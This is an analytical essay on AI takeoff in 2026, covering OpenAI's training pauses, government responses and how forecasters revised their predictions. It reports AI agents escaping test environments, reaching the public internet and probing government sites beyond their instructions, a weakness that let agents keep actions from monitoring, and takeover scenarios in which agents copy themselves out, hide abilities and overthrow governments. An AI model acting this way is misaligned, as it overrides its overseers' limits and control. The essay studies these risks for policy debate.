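The second discovery came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rules on dangerous capabilities. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

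Under those rules, OpenAI had promised to pause development at the critical level until it had better safeguards. Now that the condition for a pause had been met, OpenAI partly kept its promise. It stopped work on Astra that did not meet a stricter security standard and let the rest continue. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold. It released Astra before the end of that month, less than eight weeks after the first announcement, and described it as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed (OpenAI, 2026).

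On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because its models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. There were good reasons to do so, since the old framework included too little about the danger of a model escaping during training, and several of the new requirements were stricter. But a stopping rule doesn't bind a company very tightly if the company can rewrite it just as it takes effect.

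### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced a pause on the same day, four weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face breach. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller runs continued. Forlini notes that the company had never before paused development over safety.

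The changes placed a considerable burden on OpenAI. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power of the work it covered. Staff who received an alert about a possible serious breach now had to stop the run unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The effect on the overall pace is less clear, since other models used most of the computing power freed by the restrictions on Astra. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not join in. Days earlier it had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

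On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web reached the public internet during training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed this could not happen. The company stopped that run, and then all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. This second pause was broader than the first but shorter, ending on 1 October after eleven days.

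On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments and fixed the flaws they found. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the output also stops if that system fails. OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet safety standards.

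OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, proposes a stricter rule, under which OpenAI and other developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would put the burden of proof on developers, but OpenAI would still judge its own evidence. In November, it began letting METR and three other outside groups assess its safeguards from inside the company.

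Outside checks are needed. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

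### What governments did

No government ordered either pause, and none had ordered a halt by early December. The table's count starts on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Weeks after 21 July | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its first pause | 4 | A law, since OpenAI could resume when it chose |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces its second pause | 9 | The same |
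| Late September | The US and China agree to share information on AI dangers | 9 | A treaty or matching national laws |
| By mid-October | The European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | 12 | A decision under the EU's AI Act |
| By 18 November | California sues OpenAI | 17 | A court order |
| November | The US and China discuss "joint guardrails" | 15 to 19 | A treaty or matching national laws |
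| 30 November | Britain proposes an international agreement on human control | 19 | Agreement among states, then national laws |
| By 4 December | Members of the US Congress have three proposals for regulating frontier AI | 19 | A vote of Congress and the president's signature |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal investigations | 19 | A decision under the AI Act |

Of these governments, only the European Commission already has strong powers over the most advanced models. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) said the Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, said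 formal investigations could open as soon as December. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this testing. If they are right, the Commission could keep a dangerous model off the European market but could do little about one that escaped before release.

The American proposals would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which makes it the closest of the three to a legal basis for a controlled takeoff.

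Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's doubling time:

18 months ÷ 3.6 months per doubling = 5 doublings

That is a 32-fold rise in the time horizon, or five doublings, after the bill became law. In the earlier worked example, AI became too dangerous to stop only six doublings after the danger sign.

President Trump has shown little interest in a halt. In September, he and President Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers, and the US government then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. But Trump also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. After the two met again in November, Trump gave no details of the guardrails they had discussed. In its account, China said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race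 has a new front* (2026).

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants other countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. In his announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. But he has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so the proposal puts no new duty on developers for now.

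California's lawsuit against OpenAI could legally bind the developer sooner. The state accuses OpenAI of letting agents escape from test environments at least 80 times, and wants a court to order safeguards. If the state wins, OpenAI would have to train more carefully but would not have to stop training.

### Whether the signs worked

Supporters of waiting can point to several successes. The warning signs came before any catastrophe, and from models that people could still shut down. OpenAI, a leading company, stopped valuable work twice. It responded better the second time, when its monitors caught the September escape, whereas the July breach had gone unnoticed for a week. The heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. A short pause may also have been the right length if the problem was a flaw in containment, which a company can fix before resuming work.

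But the August repairs did not last long, and OpenAI resumed training within weeks both times. It put its first "critical" model on general sale between the two pauses or very soon after the second began. Nineteen weeks after the first disclosure, no government had imposed a halt, and by METR's estimate the time horizon would have more than doubled in that time. An alarming incident was not enough to make governments act at emergency speed. They may still act, since four and a half months is a short time for a legislature.

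The case for waiting assumes that warning signs will come and that they will prompt a strong enough response. The record supports the first assumption better than the second. Signs came, and companies responded by improving containment, which is easier than proving that a model would behave well if containment failed. The developer still decided whether to resume. A worse incident might have produced a stronger response, but a plan that depends on one can work only if people survive it.

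### Acting before the next warning shot

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called on governments to "act now" instead of waiting for another warning shot (a harmful or alarming incident short of catastrophe). Miotti's article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), appeared in Time on 23 September, two days before OpenAI announced its second pause. It asks for a prohibition on superintelligence, which suggests that someone can favor banning only superintelligence over halting AI development early and still think the ban is urgent.

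MIRI's "off switch" is the set of laws and monitoring that governments would need to halt AI development. It is meant to be ready whether or not a warning comes, and building it could take years. MIRI thinks it could also appeal to people with other worries about AI, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism.

A disaster that the United States or the wider world recognised as a warning shot might then persuade governments to use the switch. MIRI imagines a short pause, preferably international, during which governments would prepare a moratorium that could last. If other countries' AI did not yet pose a threat, the United States could stop alone and use its pause as leverage for a global one. MIRI adds that governments might use the switch without a warning shot, because nobody can guarantee that one will come before the catastrophe.

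In the summer of 2026, governments had no off switch for AI development. OpenAI now has a 35-second off switch for its own research models, but it works only on OpenAI's computers, and only OpenAI decides when to use it. A government that became convinced of the danger now would still have to locate the chips, write the rules and win over its rivals. Chan and colleagues want similar preparation without making a global halt the goal. MIRI expects its plan to become much less promising if the chip supply chain expands first.

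## What each side predicted, and who has changed their mind

By late 2026, people who had argued about takeoff for years had a lot of new evidence, and some had changed their minds, though it is easy to overcount them. A real change of mind requires an earlier forecast, an event that bears on it, and a later statement that differs from the forecast. People can also change their minds about when superintelligence will arrive without changing their views on how suddenly it will come or what governments should do.

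### The 2021 conversations

The best-documented forecasts come from chatroom conversations that Yudkowsky held with other researchers in late 2021. MIRI's index page for them summarises the disagreement about takeoff. Christiano thought GPT-3 was already essentially the right technology, and that developers would scale it up over the coming decades as its effects gradually grew. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build generally intelligent AI, and that once somebody did, it would probably surprise people and very quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

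Christiano has been closer to right about the technology, since today's leading models are still language models with a lot of extra training. But progress has been much faster than "decades" suggests.

In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a conversation from that September, Christiano described the disagreement as "innovation" versus "industry". An industry such as semiconductors improves steadily because many firms compete to improve it. A clever innovation can appear suddenly, but it usually starts small and has become an industry by the time it has large effects. Christiano thought that nuclear weapons were about as sudden as a technology could plausibly be, and that Yudkowsky expected AI to be far more sudden. Yudkowsky agreed that he expected AI to be different from earlier technologies.

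They tested these ideas on the game of Go. Christiano first guessed that AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, was five or six years ahead of the earlier trend. Then he did the sum again using Elo points, a measure of playing strength. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress in about 5 years, or 11 years ahead of schedule

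After allowing for faster hardware and an unreliable rating method, he settled on about ten years and agreed that this was "a lot bigger than 5". Ten years is just enough to count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard. The result did not change his forecast for AI in general, because he thought so few people had worked on Go that large gains were easy to make.

Yudkowsky made one clearly testable prediction. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he denied that world output would double over four years before AI transformed the world, so such a doubling would count against him. None has happened yet, but as the earlier projection of AI revenue showed, one could still come only months before the most extreme change.

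They also disagreed about how people would react. Christiano predicted that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and everyone was probably alarmed. Yudkowsky answered that the world was alarmed about Covid too, yet rich countries let drug regulators work at their usual pace and did not rush to build more vaccine factories. Each was partly right about 2026. AI agents were breaking into companies and many people were frightened, but no government had ordered a halt.

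### EfficientZero

In November 2021, Yudkowsky said in Christiano and Yudkowsky that the results of a new AI program, EfficientZero, looked like "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view. EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games well from about two hours of play. An outside estimate suggested that it needed only a quarter as much practice as the best version of MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program.

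Christiano was not very surprised by EfficientZero. He guessed that the amount of practice needed had fallen fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and fourfold again with EfficientZero, a fast but fairly steady decline. A small academic group, not MuZero, had held the record for learning from so little play, and just combining the group's method with MuZero's would have beaten both. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had already tried hard at the same problem and failed, because he would then have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of making big progress.

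Yudkowsky replied that the research leading to world-changing AI might be just as neglected. Christiano accepted that his forecast depended on this not happening. He expected anything close to transformative AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021, and was willing to bet against a small group overtaking everyone. He said a big AI application from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would "seriously challenge" his view.

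Nothing of that kind has clearly happened since. The main advances have come from well-funded companies working on language models, the most crowded part of the field. This is decent evidence for Christiano's account of how AI develops, though the account would still be wrong if the new kind of AI that Byrnes expects arrived.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found few forecasts to disagree on because Yudkowsky's boldest predictions were about what happens after AI crosses a threshold. Before that, both expected AI to keep improving, though only Christiano expected large economic effects. Christiano offered to predict benchmark results in advance, and complained that Yudkowsky had no short-term predictions about how AI would differ from other technologies. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano rarely said which concrete events were compatible with his view. They also disagreed about what it meant when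 shares fell on news that the Chinese property firm Evergrande was in trouble. Yudkowsky took it as proof that investors fail to anticipate things smoothly. Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen 2.5% over the previous two weeks and only 1.5% since, and told readers to draw whatever lesson they liked.

### The olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one useful question, in comments on their conversations, which was whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored high enough for gold. Each solved five of the six problems but not the hardest, which Christiano had given an AI less than a 4% chance of solving under contest conditions.

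Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but by how much? If we treat the two numbers as the predictions of two rival views, the gold changes the odds between them like this:

new odds = old odds × (16% ÷ 8%) = old odds × 2

Someone who had given Yudkowsky's view a one-in-three chance of being right should therefore have raised that chance to one in two. Christiano had described a similar update in February 2022, when he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He does not seem to have published revised figures after the result.

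Doubling the odds is a modest change, and even that probably overstates the evidence for jumps. Both men thought a gold unlikely. The question also tested how fast AI would progress more than whether progress would be smooth or sudden, and AI had reached silver standard the year before. If a third forecaster had expected fast, smooth progress and given a gold a 50% chance, the result would favour that forecaster over Yudkowsky by about three to one, and over Christiano by more than six to one.

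### From village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky made an older prediction that is easier to compare with events. In essays from 2008, he argued that people picture intelligence as a scale running from the village idiot to Einstein, but that the two are almost at the same point on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. He therefore predicted that an improving AI would pass from one to the other almost at once, leaving people hardly any time with AI of roughly human ability.

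Collier argued that this prediction had failed, and on the ordinary reading she is right. Language models have performed within the human range for several years. Even in mathematics, their scores on one benchmark took about two years to rise from an ordinary graduate student's level to an olympiad medallist's.

A defender could say that Yudkowsky was comparing distances between minds, not giving a timetable, and that a few years is very short compared with the millions that evolution took. On that reading his claim could still be right, but it would lose most of its practical importance, because a few years is long enough for people to study near-human AI and, in principle, to pass laws about it.

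In March 2023, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would get. This changed his view of how far language models could go and made him more worried, but it did not concern how fast AI would cross the human range. Neither he nor MIRI appears to have withdrawn the older claim, and MIRI still publishes the milder version that Greenblatt disputed. MIRI holds that its case does not depend on a sudden jump, so it has little reason to track how its predictions about one turn out.

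### Changes in the expected date

The AI Futures Project has dated its revisions most carefully. Its founder, Kokotajlo, already had a good forecasting record when he started it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that his 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", read in 2025 like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. The project's scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025 and described superintelligence arriving in 2027. When the team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he saw an even chance of superintelligence. By publication he had moved it to 2028.

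The authors have since changed their forecasts in both directions. Among the milestones in the table, an automated coder is an AI that could replace a company's whole programming staff, and a superhuman coder is slightly stronger. A superhuman AI researcher could also replace the company's human researchers. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as good as top experts at nearly every cognitive task.

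| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 | Starting point |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in early 2032 | Corrections to their model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder in mid-2030 | Faster progress in programming |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New ways of estimating |
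| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast in December mostly because it found flaws in its first model, not because of events. The model had not properly allowed for research getting harder, had overestimated how much weaker AIs would speed up research, and had left out the chips that experiments need. Fixing such problems moved the model's date for full coding automation three to five years later. The project was right to change its forecast, but it would be a mistake to cite the change as evidence that AI had slowed down.

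Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Later data raised the figure to about 75%.

The April revision meets the test for a change of mind. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for it, including new models that kept METR's time horizon on its faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his guess of what full coding automation would require, from a three-year time horizon at 80% success to a one-year horizon.

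Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast most sharply in November. They calculated that, if METR was right, AI had already sped up Anthropic's progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. In August their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. At that time Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Three months later the whole group thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

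Others moved in the same direction. Cotra's 2020 report gave 2050 as the median date for AI with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's. By November 2026 she was taking seriously an extrapolation that led to superintelligence within a year, though she called it naive. In October 2023 Christiano put the chance of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. The milestones differ, but that can't plausibly explain the whole change. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, adds that Christiano stressed how uncertain the timing is.

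Many of these people were reacting to the same heavily redacted report on one company, so their updates are less independent than they look. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the speed of their own work. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

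Still, most forecasters had underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they expected within six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

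### Changes in expected suddenness

An earlier takeoff is not necessarily a more sudden one. Davidson's 2023 model had a median date of 2043 for full automation. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he updated strongly towards AI soon automating all AI research, because AI was speeding up research more than he had realised and improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion after that point. An explosion would require AI's improvement of itself to keep accelerating even if companies got no more chips, and a speed-up that began while people still did much of the work is only indirect evidence about whether that would happen.

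The AI Futures team also changed their view of how sudden progress would be, though at different times. *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving about a year after automated coding. In December 2025 the team forecast a slower typical takeoff, mainly because they adopted a new way of estimating whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research. Under the old model's median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model, better research judgement alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the one before.

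Lifland gave his own forecast in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. His median for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence was two years, but he gave a one-in-five chance that it would take more than about ten. He considered slow takeoffs plausible but less pressing, since people could do something about them later. The episode came out in August 2026, but his figures date from before the April revision and match the estimates he had published in December, so the interview doesn't show a new change of mind.

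By November the authors' forecasts implied a faster takeoff. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They also expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, so they must have thought the gap between the two could easily be a few months.

Christiano's position is harder to classify, because the ending of his scenario now looks rather like that of the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky described in 2021. As Häggström describes Christiano's scenario, a group of AI agents first takes control of the company that built them. They then copy themselves outside the company, billions of copies take over the internet's infrastructure, and they overthrow the American government. Yudkowsky's example was an AI inside DeepMind that hid its abilities, built a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet and stole computing power to improve it.

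But Christiano never denied that the final stage could be fast. In 2021 he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, and his scenario comes after years of visible progress and several break-ins by AI agents. If superintelligence arrived within a year, world output would probably not have time to double over four years first, as his 2018 essay predicted it would. He has plainly changed his mind about dates. He does not appear to have published a new probability for a fast takeoff, and Yudkowsky has not published a revised forecast of how sudden the change will be.

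### Changes in preferred policy

Yudkowsky's policy proposals changed more than his forecast did. In September 2021, according to MIRI, he suggested preparing for large, secret alignment experiments and finding more exceptional researchers. He also predicted that governments would not prepare for AI or coordinate competently. In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, he called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. MIRI explained its own move into policy in early 2024 by saying that alignment research was going too slowly and that the public and governments had become more receptive, neither of which is a new belief about sudden jumps in AI progress.

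Christiano moved from a conditional pause towards an immediate one. In October 2023 he wrote that a lasting, well-enforced global pause would reduce risk further than companies' own stopping rules, but that it would have significant drawbacks and be hard to achieve. He supported the stopping rules as a way to get most of the benefit. Now, according to Patel, he wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. His reason is that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion, and the companies could then no longer risk slowing down even if their models were going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano recently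 joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

Lifland and colleagues at AI Futures have kept the same basic plan but want it much sooner. Plan A puts the deal between the United States and China in 2029. They now consider that too late, because a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, and they call for an industry-wide pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement.

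The leaders of the AI companies have also changed their positions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in February 2023 that it was safest to build AGI soon and have a slow takeoff, partly because starting early would leave less of a computing overhang. He added that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of training compute. So when he called for the industry to slow down in 2026, he was partly acting on a view he already held in 2023.

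Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, changed his position more sharply. In January 2026 he wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. By early December he had published a second essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*, it sets out five things that AI legislation should include and the steps Anthropic has taken alone. His co-founder Kaplan also shifted, first defending Anthropic's retreat from its stopping rule and later signing a request for help in slowing down.

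These statements are weaker evidence of a change of mind than a forecaster's dated probabilities. A company can ask for rules that bind everyone while it keeps racing, and it may gain from those rules if it is already ahead. Even a sincere request may fail. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

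Forecasters can also agree on much of what to do even when their forecasts differ widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher who had argued in 2025 that full automation was probably decades away. Erdil's median date for full automation is still 2040. He sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Patel had expected a debate, but both thought that even a 20% chance called for a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a global treaty.
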